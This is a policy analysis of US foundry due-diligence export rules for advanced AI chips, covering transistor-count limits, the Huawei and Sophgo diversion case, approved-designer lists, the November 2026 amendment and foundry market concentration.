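The rule's text has no separate figure for 2028, so read literally, it would lower the limit for chips without HBM back to 30 billion for a year and then raise it to 40 billion. This is almost certainly a drafting error, but the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted it unchanged in the February 2025 correction. A worse error is that one paragraph tells foundries to presume a chip is controlled if the package has *fewer* than 30 billion transistors, while under the explanation published with the rule, the presumption applies to packages that *exceed* the limit. Foundries presumably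 follow the explanation, but a company facing a large fine could use the contradiction in its defense.

Until the end of 2026, the limit is 30 billion transistors for every chip. The later allowances probably reflect the growth of ordinary processors, though they may be too small to keep up with it. Apple's phone processors went from 11.8 billion transistors in 2020 to 19 billion in 2023, or about 17 per cent more each year. The allowance rises from 35 to 40 billion over two years, or about 7 per cent a year.

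### Counting the transistors in Huawei's die

The Ascend 910B die is a useful test of these limits because TSMC made it on a 7-nanometre process for a customer that apparently misdescribed it. Huawei does not appear to have published the die's area, so the count below uses the three sizes from the earlier calculation of wafers and yields, where about 650 square millimetres fitted best.

The transistor count also depends on density. TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, but fast processors use larger transistors and more widely spaced circuits. Nvidia's A100, made on the same generation of process, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, or about 66 million per square millimetre. The table uses the higher density for the rule's quick calculation and the A100's density as a guess at the result of counting transistors in the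 layout.

| Die area (mm²) | Count from area and highest density | Likely count from the layout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 456 | 41.5 billion | 29.9 billion |
| 650 | 59.2 billion | 42.6 billion |
| 800 | 72.8 billion | 52.5 billion |

The die measures 650 square millimetres, so either method gives it well over 30 billion transistors. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC could not have cleared it by transistor count, regardless of what Sophgo said about its performance.

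The 2023 red flag was much less likely to catch it. At the A100's density, the die would have about 43 billion transistors, below the red flag's threshold of 50 billion. And if the die left TSMC without packaging, as TechInsights suspected, TSMC would not have handled the HBM that the red flag also required. This suggests that the red flag could have reassured a foundry about the sort of chip BIS wanted to stop. It doesn't excuse TSMC, which had other grounds for suspicion if the design was as recognisable as Heim believes.

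Under the present rule, the smallest die, at 456 square millimetres, fails the quick calculation by a wide margin but could narrowly pass a transistor count from the layout if its transistors are no more densely packed than the A100's. Yet the original Ascend 910, whose compute die is that size, belongs in 3A090.a according to Huawei's own performance figures.

### Splitting a processor into small dies

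A limit on each die would be easy to avoid. A designer could split the 650-square-millimetre processor, which has 59.2 billion transistors by the quick calculation, into two dies of 325 square millimetres. Each would have 29.6 billion transistors and pass without the foundry needing to open the layout file. A packaging company could then mount the two dies side by side, with dense wiring between them, and restore most of the original processor's performance.

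The halves of a split design need extra circuits to communicate, which in practice would probably push the designer to three dies instead of two, and joining the dies takes advanced packaging. But chip companies already split designs for commercial reasons, since smaller dies have fewer defects and designers can combine them into a processor larger than any single die. Huawei's 910C, for example, uses two dies in one package.

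For this reason the rule uses an aggregated approximated transistor count, which is the sum for all the advanced logic dies in the final package. Two dies with 29.6 billion transistors each add up to 59.2 billion, so the package fails. The rule does not add up separate packages on the same circuit board, although data centres link thousands of them. Links between packages are slower than links inside one, but many AI workloads tolerate the lower speed.

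*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a South Korean electronics newspaper, describes the November 2026 amendment as a response to a scheme in which Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip so that its transistor count stays under the limit, and order it from a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan. The report does not identify a company that has done this. Under the amendment, designers based in China, Singapore, Malaysia and certain other countries, or owned from them, can no longer rely on the transistor count. A correct count of the final package would defeat the simplest version of the scheme, so the change suggests that BIS doubts either the honesty of the count or its value as a test.

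The foundry can count the transistors in each die, but if another company does the packaging, that company knows how many dies go in each package, so the two have to share information to work out the total. If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other restricted destinations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the foundry's count as reliable. Otherwise, a packaging company approved by BIS has to confirm the total.

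This is difficult because the foundry needs the packaging company's statement before it ships the wafers, when no package exists yet. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that the packaging company can only describe the planned product, and that even this requires technical details from the foundry. The association proposed dropping the advance statement when the wafers go to an approved packaging company. The count could then be done on the finished package before it goes to the customer.

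That would produce a better count, and the packaging company would still face the presumption when it shipped the finished chips. But the dies would have left the foundry before anyone checked them. If the packaging company made a mistake or an employee diverted the wafers, the foundry could do no more than TSMC could when it discovered where Sophgo's dies had gone. Keeping the advance statement and requiring another count afterwards would give both companies a reason to notice a change of plan, but it would also add paperwork.

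The association also noted that BIS's criteria allow firms that only test chips onto the approved list, even though these firms can't verify the count. It asked for the statement to come from whoever assembles the package. This seems clearly right, since a tester receives a sealed product and would have to rely on the assembler to know what is inside.

### Ordinary chips that fail and accelerators that pass

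A transistor limit catches some chips that have little to do with AI training. Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, a network switch chip from 2019, has about 31 billion transistors, and the Chinese carmaker Nio says its NX9031 driving processor has more than 50 billion. Most phone processors fall under the limit. Xiaomi's XRING O1, made at 3 nanometres, has 19 billion transistors on 109 square millimetres, and even the quick calculation puts it at only about 22 billion.

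When a chip fails the count, the foundry can still apply for a licence or, if BIS trusts the designer, accept the designer's performance figures. Broadcom is on the approved list, so its switch chips don't depend on the count. BIS expected the January 2025 rule to produce 375 extra licence applications a year, a small number for an industry of this size, although the estimate predates the November 2026 restrictions. A few months' delay could be serious for a new designer that isn't on the list. But there is good reason to set the limit low and accept some false alarms, because nobody can recall an accelerator die released by mistake, and a switch chip delayed by mistake can still ship later.

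The chip industry's main complaint is that the presumption also covers much smaller chips if their node is advanced enough, and somebody then has to vouch for them. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they are "unlikely to be used in AI training". In case BIS objected, the association suggested limiting the exemption to chips without HBM or something equivalent, such as a connection to another die. The narrower version is much safer, because without that condition a designer could divide an accelerator into five or six exempt dies and the foundry would have no duty to ask where they were going.

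It also asked for relief for prototypes. Foundries often put several customers' designs on one "multi-project" wafer so that they can share the cost of the masks, typically making a few hundred dies of each design. The association proposed a ceiling of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers for each customer on each run. Six hundred dies is trivial compared with the nearly 3 million that Huawei allegedly obtained, though a customer could repeat the order under several names. The association also wanted BIS to exempt the test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process, which are even less of a concern because the foundry gets them back after packaging.

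Accelerators that pass the test are a bigger problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that a package under the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, but there are at least two well-known counterexamples. Google's TPU v4 has the arrangement of 131,072 multipliers described above, running at 1.05 gigahertz. Google has reported that it has 22 billion transistors on a 7-nanometre die of less than 600 square millimetres, with HBM. Its TPP of about 4,400 is under the main threshold, but its performance density is at least 7.3, so it falls under 3A090.a. The quick calculation could give it as many as 55 billion transistors, but a count from the layout would put it under the limit.

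The other chip is the first accelerator from the American company Groq, a 14-nanometre chip with 26.8 billion transistors and no HBM. It performs up to 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 6,000, above even the main threshold. Google is an approved designer and doesn't need the transistor test, but an unknown company with a similar design might be able to use it.

These chips can pass because multipliers need few transistors. If each takes roughly 10,000, the TPU v4's 131,072 multipliers account for only about 1.3 billion of its 22 billion transistors. Most of the rest store data, move it around and control the calculations. A designer who knows exactly which calculations the chip will perform can use fewer transistors for these tasks, while the A100 has to handle many kinds of program.

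Even so, the limit restricts how powerful such a chip can be. The TPU v4 delivers about 200 units of TPP per billion transistors, and Groq's chip about 224. Nvidia's H100, with 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800, delivers 198. At 200 per billion, a package just under the limit would have a TPP of about 6,000, somewhat more than an A100's and a little under two-fifths of an H100's. At the same ratio, a chip with 10 billion transistors, the exemption threshold proposed by industry, would have a TPP of about 2,000, enough to fall under 3A090.a if its die area is small enough.

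Designers may be able to beat that ratio by dropping support for longer numbers. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the bit length, while TPP grows only in proportion to it, so a chip built solely for 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic could get more TPP from the same number of transistors. Such a chip would be better suited to running finished models than to training new ones, because training usually needs at least some longer numbers.

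## The US rule that makes foundries check their customers

A foundry can clear a small chip by its transistor count, but for a larger chip it has to decide whether to believe the customer's description. Before 2025, it could usually rely on what the customer said unless something looked wrong. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule limits whose statements a foundry can rely on.

### What a foundry has to presume

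The rule's presumption is in a note to class 3A090.a of the US control list, and it binds packaging companies as well as foundries. They must presume that an advanced-node logic chip belongs in the class and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. Without the second presumption, a customer whose accelerator falls below the main TPP threshold could try to avoid the controls by describing it as a processor for cameras or cars.

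A company that can't overcome the presumption has to treat the chip as a 3A090.a chip, however slow it is. Distributors and server makers can classify the same chip by its actual performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also excluded items classified as computers from the presumption, so the rule mostly matters when a foundry sends chips to a designer or a packaging company.

The presumption removes the advantage that an unlisted company has under the Entity List. If nobody vouches for an unknown designer's large chip, the foundry has to treat the chip as controlled. An evader therefore gains nothing by setting up a new company unless that company can also get someone to vouch for it.

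### Three ways to overcome the presumption

In the version of January 2025, any one of these is enough:

- An approved or authorized designer supplies a datasheet or similar statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, which shows that the chip is outside 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and states that the finished package is below the transistor limit.
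- An approved packaging company packages the die and makes the same statement about the transistors.

The designer's statement is by far the most useful, because it works for a chip of any size. It is also the hardest to check, because the foundry can count transistors but, as the last section explained, can't easily measure performance before the chip exists. BIS accepts the risk of a false statement from designers that it has vetted or that come from friendly countries. It accepts the two transistor counts because the company making the statement has the silicon and doesn't need to rely on the customer.

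None of this helps with a chip that really is in 3A090.a. TSMC may rely on Nvidia's datasheets because Nvidia is an approved designer, but those datasheets put its leading accelerators in that class. The foundry then needs a licence, where the destination requires one, or an exception. The main exception for manufacturing, License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets companies ship controlled chips for development, production or storage to private firms outside Macau and the D:5 countries, provided that the firms have no parent in those places. In January 2025 BIS stopped 3A090.a chips from using this exception unless they came from an approved or authorized designer. Nvidia's chips still qualified, but an unknown designer's did not, even if it reported their specifications accurately.

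### Whom BIS trusts

The original list of approved designers had 33 companies. Most were large American ones, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, and Tesla. The foreign ones included MediaTek and Realtek from Taiwan, Sony from Japan, and Infineon from Germany. Cerebras, which makes AI accelerators the size of a whole wafer, was one of the few young companies on the list.

The 24 approved packaging companies include TSMC, Intel, Amkor and ASE. 이 notes that six are South Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. China's JCET and Tongfu, two of the world's largest packaging companies, can't join the list because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excludes any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS explained that such companies might face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information"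 to foundries.

Other companies can apply to either list if they already do this kind of work or have credible plans to. An applicant has to disclose its ownership and keep the information up to date. A committee of several US agencies then considers the applicant's record on export controls, its relationships with other companies, its ability to prevent diversion and the export controls of its home country. The committee can ask for a site visit, and can later suspend or remove a company. A rejected applicant faces no new licence requirement, which BIS pointed out so that companies wouldn't be afraid to apply.

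Authorized designers get much lighter treatment. A company qualifies if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in an A:1 or A:5 country, neither it nor its ultimate parent is located in Macau or a D:5 country, and it agrees to give the foundry certain information. BIS doesn't vet it first, because the qualifying places account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue and BIS could not have vetted every designer in them before the rule took effect. But a company can acquire a headquarters in Taiwan fairly easily. BIS meant the arrangement to be temporary, and originally planned to require an application from every authorized designer after 13 April 2026.

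### The vetting form and the quarterly reports

In exchange for this lighter treatment, the foundry has to complete a vetting form for each authorized designer. The questions cover whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it or any other party to the deal appears on the US government's combined list of restricted parties, and whether there are general warning signs, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. A "yes" that the foundry can't explain counts as a red flag, which the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

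The foundry sends the form to BIS with a quarterly report, which names the designer and its products and gives the quantity sold. Each report is due a month after the quarter ends. The quarters end in January, April, July and October, so a shipment on 1 February doesn't have to appear in a report until 31 May. This is too slow to stop a single shipment but fast enough to interrupt a scheme like Sophgo's. If TSMC made 2.9 million dies over about seven quarters, it shipped roughly 400,000 a quarter. A report with that number beside the name of an obscure designer would have given BIS good reason to ask questions in the first year. (Sophgo itself could not have been an authorized designer, because it is Chinese, but a front in Taiwan could be.)

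It is unclear which chips the reports must cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for those "specified or presumed to be specified" under 3A090.a. If an authorized designer falsely states that its accelerator is outside 3A090.a, the statement overcomes the presumption. A foundry could then argue that the chip is no longer presumed to be in 3A090.a and leave it out, so the reports would miss the kind of false statement they are meant to expose. BIS probably intended to cover every chip that starts out under the presumption, since the purpose was to let the government see how foundries verify designers' claims, and it could easily make this explicit.

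BIS doesn't seem to have expected the checks to take long. It estimated that the new applications and reports would add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or less than 14 minutes each. That is enough time to look up a name on a list of restricted parties, but far too little to work out who owns a chain of holding companies.

### Eighteen months of doubt

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the foundry rule on 16 January 2025, a day after the AI Diffusion Rule, on which it depended. The foundry rule set out when a foundry had to treat a chip as 3A090.a, and the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world. Foundries had to comply from 31 January. A table in the control list at first left 3A090.a out of the licence requirement altogether. BIS corrected the table in February and explained that chips covered by the foundry presumption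 needed a licence worldwide, while other 3A090.a chips needed one only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the announcement was guidance, and the formal repeal came only in November 2026. The worldwide licence requirement therefore stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after BIS said it would not enforce the rule that created it. A foundry with an unverified chip for a customer in Switzerland could reasonably have concluded that it needed a licence, since BIS had never withdrawn the foundry rule, but it could also have concluded that it didn't. Morrison Foerster describes wider uncertainty in this period about which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were still valid, especially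 those that restated earlier guidance.

The treatment of Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also caused confusion. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that a seller needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Officials disagreed about whether the earlier rules had left a loophole. A foundry therefore could not tell from an address in Singapore or Taiwan whether a customer counted as Chinese.

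Six days before the April 2026 deadline for authorized designers, BIS moved it to 31 December in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). The agency wanted to give designers more time to apply and itself more time to process applications. It expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests for its advice and add 20 approved designers.

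After 31 December, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and under the note to 3A090.a the status lasts 180 days from the date of the application. A designer that applied in early June 2026 and is still waiting would therefore lose its status at the new year, but one that applies on 31 December would keep it until the end of June 2027. BIS summarised the extension as if the 180 days began at the deadline, so it may not have intended to penalise early applicants.

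A bigger problem is that the note sets no deadline for applications, although BIS's summary treats 31 December as the deadline. If the note takes precedence over the summary, a company founded in 2028 could apply and be an authorized designer for the next 180 days while BIS checked it. That is about twice as long as a foundry takes to process wafers, so a front company with a finished design might receive a large order of chips before BIS had established who owned the company. BIS could prevent this by withholding the status from new companies until it has at least checked their ownership.

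In August 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, in the letter about Huawei described earlier, pressed BIS to enforce the foundry rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes him as wanting to ensure that "chipmakers conduct adequate due diligence on their customers". His demand doesn't prove that BIS had been ignoring the rule. But if Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, couldn't tell that BIS was enforcing it, foundries may well have doubted it too.

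### The November 2026 amendment

The amendment has been in force since 19 November 2026. It stops foundries from using either transistor count to clear a chip if the designer is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or has its ultimate parent in one, 이 reports. The same applies to designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Only a statement from an approved or authorized designer can clear such a chip, whether TSMC packages it or sends it to an approved company.

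None of those five countries is in group A:1 or A:5, so a designer from one of them can't be an authorized designer. Unless the designer gets onto the approved list, the foundry needs a licence wherever the rules require one. A Chinese designer can't get onto the list either, so it has no way left to clear a chip.

In effect, BIS has turned a control on Chinese AI chips into a licence requirement for nearly every logic chip that a Chinese company designs and has made at a foreign foundry at 16/14 nanometres or below. Xiaomi's phone processor, for example, could pass under the January 2025 rule if TSMC or an approved company packaged it outside China. Since November, the foundry has had to presume that it is a data-centre AI chip. BIS can still grant the licences, and refusing one for an ordinary phone processor would be odd, but BIS now decides each case, which it didn't before.

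Israel may be a special case. It has a large chip-design industry and is in group D:4, but US chip controls have usually exempted D:4 countries that are also in A:6, as Israel is. The Bureau of Industry and Security aimed the change at designers in destinations where advanced chips require a licence, which suggests that Israeli designers can still use the transistor counts. They need them more than most designers do, because Israel is not in A:1 or A:5, so a company based there can't be an authorized designer.

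### What the presumption still does elsewhere

The November rule also repealed the worldwide licence requirement, which matters when a foundry can't clear a chip for a customer in a country such as Taiwan or Japan. The presumption appears to still apply there. BIS describes the amendment as reducing the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in certain places, so designers elsewhere presumably still face it and can still use all three ways.

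But the presumption only decides a chip's class. The foundry needs a licence only if another provision requires one for that class, and those provisions now cover much less of the world. Judging by the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary and Morrison Foerster's guide, they apply to shipments to D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries and the five new ones, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The new controls on data centres that serve such companies can also require a licence.

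TSMC therefore probably no longer needs a licence to deliver a large, unverified chip to an ordinary Taiwanese customer in Taiwan. BIS's summary describes the repeal without mentioning a separate worldwide requirement for foundries, though BIS could have kept one. The destination still matters if the chip is sent to another country during production. Two of the approved packaging companies are KESM, from Malaysia, and HT Micron, from Brazil, so a foundry that sends either of them presumed 3A090.a dies now needs a licence or the manufacturing exception.

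If this reading is right, the amendment made the rule stricter for designers from listed countries and weaker for everyone else. It also makes the 31 December deadline matter much less. A Taiwanese designer that never applies for approval will lose its authorized status, and its large chips will be presumed to fall under 3A090.a, but that has little effect on the designer if the chips stay in countries where no licence is needed. BIS could also stop receiving reports on that designer, since the quarterly reports cover only authorized designers.

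### Three test orders

The table shows the effect of these changes by applying each version of the rule to the same orders. The 2023 version is BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November of that year and includes the 50-billion-transistor red flag. The table assumes that the foundry follows the rules and that the customer lies when lying helps it.

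| Order | 2023 | January 2025 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophgo's 7 nm die, about 650 mm² | Probably passes | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Malaysian front, 7 nm dies of 300 mm² | Passes | Passes on a transistor count | Needs BIS approval or a licence |
| Taiwanese designer with a hidden Chinese owner, large 7 nm die | Passes | Passes, with reports to BIS | Passes unless someone finds the owner |

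Sophgo's order is the one case that the January 2025 rule clearly fixes. In 2023 Sophgo could misstate the die's performance, and the die was probably too small to raise the red flag. But the die is well over the 2025 limit, and Sophgo's statement would not have counted under that rule because the company is Chinese. The November amendment would have mattered only if the die were small enough to pass a count from the layout, and Chinese designers can no longer use that option.

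The Malaysian front is a company in Penang that secretly works for a Chinese buyer. It orders dies of 300 square millimetres, each with about 27 billion transistors by the quick calculation. In 2023 Malaysia was not a destination that required a licence, and the dies were too small to trigger the red flag. Under the 2025 rule, the front could send them to an approved packaging company, which would count one die per package and truthfully report a transistor count below the limit.

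The front wouldn't need to misreport the count. If its die were a smaller version of Nvidia's A100, with the same performance per square millimetre, it would have a TPP of about 1,800 and a performance density of 6.04. That is enough to fall under 3A090.a, and the buyer could connect several thousand of the chips. The amendment stops this order because a Malaysian designer can no longer rely on the count. But the same people could set up in the Philippines, where designers still can because the country is in none of the listed groups. BIS anticipated this, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries, though presumably only once someone has noticed the problem.

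The Taiwanese designer does best under every version. In 2023 it only had to hide its owner and the chip's final destination. It didn't need to lie about the chip itself, since a 3A090.a chip for a customer in Taiwan required no licence. In January 2025 it became an authorized designer by default, so its own statement could clear the chip, though the foundry had to fill in the vetting form and send BIS quarterly figures. Now it may not need that status, because a delivery inside Taiwan probably needs no licence even if nobody vouches for the chip. If the foundry discovers the Chinese parent, however, the designer loses its authorized status and can no longer rely on the transistor counts, and the foundry needs a licence.

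### Finding a hidden owner

The rules mostly depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. This works well for a normal corporate group, but a Chinese company that wants to avoid the rules can have a trusted individual hold a chip designer's shares, or control the designer through a loan or a contract to buy everything it makes. Several Chinese investors can also each take a minority stake, so that no single company is the parent.

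In March 2025, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had used a company in Samoa as cover to set up a subsidiary in Taiwan and recruit engineers. The same corporate structure would work equally well for ordering chips.

The November rule contains a broader test: the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or D:5 countries. This would cover an individual shareholder and probably a controlling contract. But BIS attaches the test to the new control on remote access to data centres, and it isn't clear that foundries must apply it to every wafer order. I think extending it to all advanced-node orders would be the most valuable change BIS could make to the rule.

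In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies in which listed firms together own at least half. It suspended the rule that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. If Huawei secretly owned all of a Taiwanese designer, the foundry would need a licence for 3A090.a chips even without this rule, because the designer's ultimate parent would be Chinese. The rule would add most where several listed companies share ownership and none of them is the parent, or where the chip is below the 3A090 thresholds.

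A foundry can check more than the vetting form covers. It can ask for audited accounts, the names of the company's ultimate owners and the source of the money for the masks, and it can meet the engineers. A designer that orders tens of thousands of wafers should have staff who can discuss the chip, licences for the design software and customers who can confirm that they want the product. Foundries with scarce capacity can make all this a condition of the contract. Sophgo would have passed many of these checks, since it was a real chip company, but it might have struggled to produce genuine customers for nearly 3 million dies. BIS has intelligence that no foundry has, which is the best argument for making every new designer apply to BIS.

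### What the rule costs

Almost immediately, the amendment reportedly led TSMC and Samsung to pause shipments of some chips made on 16/14-nanometre processes. Morales reported that the TSMC customers affected were Chinese designers. One would expect a foundry to pause shipments when it has lost its usual way of clearing a chip and doesn't yet have a licence. The pause could end within weeks if BIS issues licences for ordinary products, or become permanent if it doesn't. Chinese designers could also turn to SMIC, which has made 14-nanometre chips since 2019. Some of the business that TSMC and Samsung lose may therefore go to the company that the United States most wants to hold back, though SMIC would have to find the capacity.

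South Korean companies worry about lost orders too. According to 이, small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor counts, and the amendment could hurt both Samsung's foundry and the Korean packaging companies on the approved list. Those packaging companies worked to get approved, but their approval is now useless for customers from the listed countries.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) had objected to the breadth of the presumption long before the amendment. It represents more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms, so its requests to exempt small chips, prototypes and test wafers, described in the last section, carry weight. But they also come from an industry that would pay for the checks and gain little directly. Members already on the approved list have less to lose, and may even benefit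 if the rule slows smaller competitors.

The rule's most serious long-term harm is probably its effect on newcomers. A new designer in Singapore with a 5-nanometre networking chip now has to get BIS's approval or hope its foundry gets a licence, while Broadcom can clear a similar chip with a datasheet. BIS's figures cover working hours but not time spent waiting, which could matter far more than the paperwork to a start-up that has paid for masks and is running out of money.

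The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that a small number of foundries can collect information on a much larger number of designers and packaging companies, which makes foundries a sensible place for the reporting duty. The rule also changes a foundry's incentives. Under the 2023 version, a foundry that accepted false specifications could say that its customer had deceived it. Now a foundry breaks the rule if it accepts an unapproved Chinese designer's specifications, whether or not they are true.

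How much diversion the rule has prevented is hard to measure, because a foundry's refusal to serve a front company is rarely reported. No teardown has publicly shown a Huawei accelerator with a TSMC die ordered after January 2025, but SemiAnalysis believed in September 2025 that shell companies were still ordering Huawei's networking switches from TSMC. Those switches might have been below the transistor limit or outside 3A090 altogether, in which case the orders would reflect the rule's limited scope rather than a violation.

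The January 2025 presumption looks well justified. It would have stopped the only large diversion that outsiders have documented, and most legitimate designers could continue much as before. The November amendment is harder to justify in its present form. It closes a gap for small dies, but it also covers phone processors and honest designers in Singapore, while the hidden owner in Taiwan may now face fewer checks. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It could reduce the damage by processing applications from the five new countries quickly and requiring ownership checks on every advanced-node customer.

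## Which accelerators and foundries a rule can bind

A foundry rule can control only the chips made in factories within its reach. For now, those factories make nearly all of the world's advanced accelerators, and TSMC makes most of them.

### Who makes the chips

The table lists recent accelerators from the main designers, who usually announce the node and often the foundry. Google has not published the node of its latest chip, so that entry is an outside estimate. The SMIC entries are based on press reports and teardowns.

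| Designer | Accelerator | Foundry | Node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Blackwell, Rubin | TSMC | 4 nm, 3 nm |
| AMD | Instinct MI350 | TSMC | 3 nm and 6 nm |
| Google | TPU v7 (Ironwood) | TSMC | Probably 3 nm |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | TSMC | 3 nm |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | TSMC | 3 nm |
| Meta | MTIA, second generation | TSMC | 5 nm |
| Cerebras | WSE-3 | TSMC | 5 nm |
| Tenstorrent | Blackhole | TSMC | 6 nm |
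| Groq | First chip, successor | GlobalFoundries, Samsung | 14 nm, 4 nm |
| Huawei | Ascend 910C | TSMC (allegedly through Sophgo), SMIC | 7 nm |
| Cambricon | Siyuan 590 | SMIC | 7 nm |
| Baidu | Kunlun | Samsung | Not public |
| ByteDance | In-house chips | Samsung | Not public |

Eight of the nine North American designers rely on TSMC. Even Intel, which has its own advanced factories, ordered its Gaudi 3 accelerator from TSMC. The last two rows come from a Financial Times report, cited by 박 (2026) in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, that named Baidu's chip unit and ByteDance, TikTok's parent, as Samsung customers. So some Chinese designers still depend on a foundry that obeys US rules.

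Foundry revenue is similarly concentrated. TSMC took in nearly $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 72.5 per cent of the world total, according to data from the research firm TrendForce reported in 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent, followed by SMIC with 5.4 per cent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

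Shares of the whole foundry market include older chips for cars and appliances, so they understate TSMC's share of accelerator production. Industry estimates usually put TSMC's share of leading-edge production for outside customers at around 90 per cent. Samsung and Intel make most of the rest, though Intel's share is small because it mostly manufactures its own processors.

No foundry publishes its output of AI computing power, but Nvidia's shipments allow a rough estimate. In October 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell processors in about a year, counting the two dies in each package separately. Each package performs about 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second and an H100 just under 1 quadrillion, so the 3 million packages had the computing power of about 6.8 million H100s.

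Suppose that Chinese foundries made enough dies in the same year for 500,000 Ascend 910Cs, which is probably an overestimate because Huawei was still using its stock of TSMC dies. CSIS reports that each 910C performs at 60 per cent of an H100, so together they would equal 300,000 H100s, or about 4 per cent of the combined total. Doubling the Chinese output would raise this share to 8 per cent, and including chips from Google, Amazon and AMD would lower it again. A rule that bound TSMC, Samsung and Intel would therefore have covered well over 90 per cent of the AI computing power made that year. It would not have covered chips already in data centres, and its share will fall if Chinese foundries grow faster than TSMC.

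A rule should still use a technical test instead of naming the three companies. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first accelerator, and the Japanese company Rapidus plans to start mass production at 2 nanometres in 2027. But a rule is much less likely to miss a new foundry than a new designer. A leading-edge factory costs well over $10 billion and takes years to build, so nobody can set one up as a front the way they can with a design company.

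TSMC can also afford to turn customers away. 蘇 reports that AI processors kept its 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines full, so if it refused a suspicious customer, another would probably buy the wafers. Samsung has more reason to want a new customer, because its revenue grew by only 1.8 per cent in the quarter and its market share fell. Regulators therefore have more reason to watch its orders.

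### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Export controls normally apply to goods that leave the country imposing them, and most of TSMC's chips start out in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule gets around this by looking at how a company made the product. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) explains, a foreign-made item can come under US rules in two ways:

- It is the direct product of certain US technology or software.
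- It comes from a plant that is itself a direct product of such technology, or that has a major component that is.

An advanced chip usually falls under US rules through both its design software and the equipment used to make it. Its designer probably used software from Synopsys or Cadence, both American companies. The foundry uses American machines to deposit and etch layers and to inspect the results, mostly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. US rules count any equipment essential to production as a major component, including test equipment. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and one essential American machine is enough to bring the chip under the rules. A machine assembled in Malaysia still counts if it is the product of US technology.

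The rule has several versions, each of which adds conditions about the product, its destination or its buyer. The version that cut off Huawei in 2020 depends on who is involved in the transaction, while the October 2022 version for advanced computing depends on what the chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) created two more. Faegre Drinker summarises one as covering certain chipmaking equipment and the other as covering certain companies on the Entity List.

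The November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the advanced computing version, according to Morrison Foerster, even though it repealed the worldwide licence requirement. An accelerator that TSMC delivers to a Taiwanese customer in Taiwan is therefore still subject to US rules, although it probably doesn't need a licence. US law forbids anyone to sell, move or service such an item while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to. BIS could also bring back a licence requirement for such deliveries without extending its jurisdiction.

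The same doctrine formally covers much of what SMIC makes, because SMIC also uses American machines, but the United States has far fewer ways to make SMIC comply.

### What a foundry has to know

BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed shipment without showing that the foundry knew anything was wrong. In a criminal case, prosecutors have to show that the violation was wilful, and an individual can face up to 20 years in prison.

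Some licence requirements apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a particular fact, such as the final user. US export rules define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more. An unresolved red flag can therefore count against a foundry. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, reports that BIS added eight red flags in December 2024.

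In the Sophgo case, TSMC could argue that Sophgo had deceived it, because the Huawei restrictions depend on knowing that Huawei is a party to the transaction. That argument would not help under the restriction on sending advanced AI chips to China if the die met the thresholds in force at the time, because that restriction depends only on the chip and the destination.

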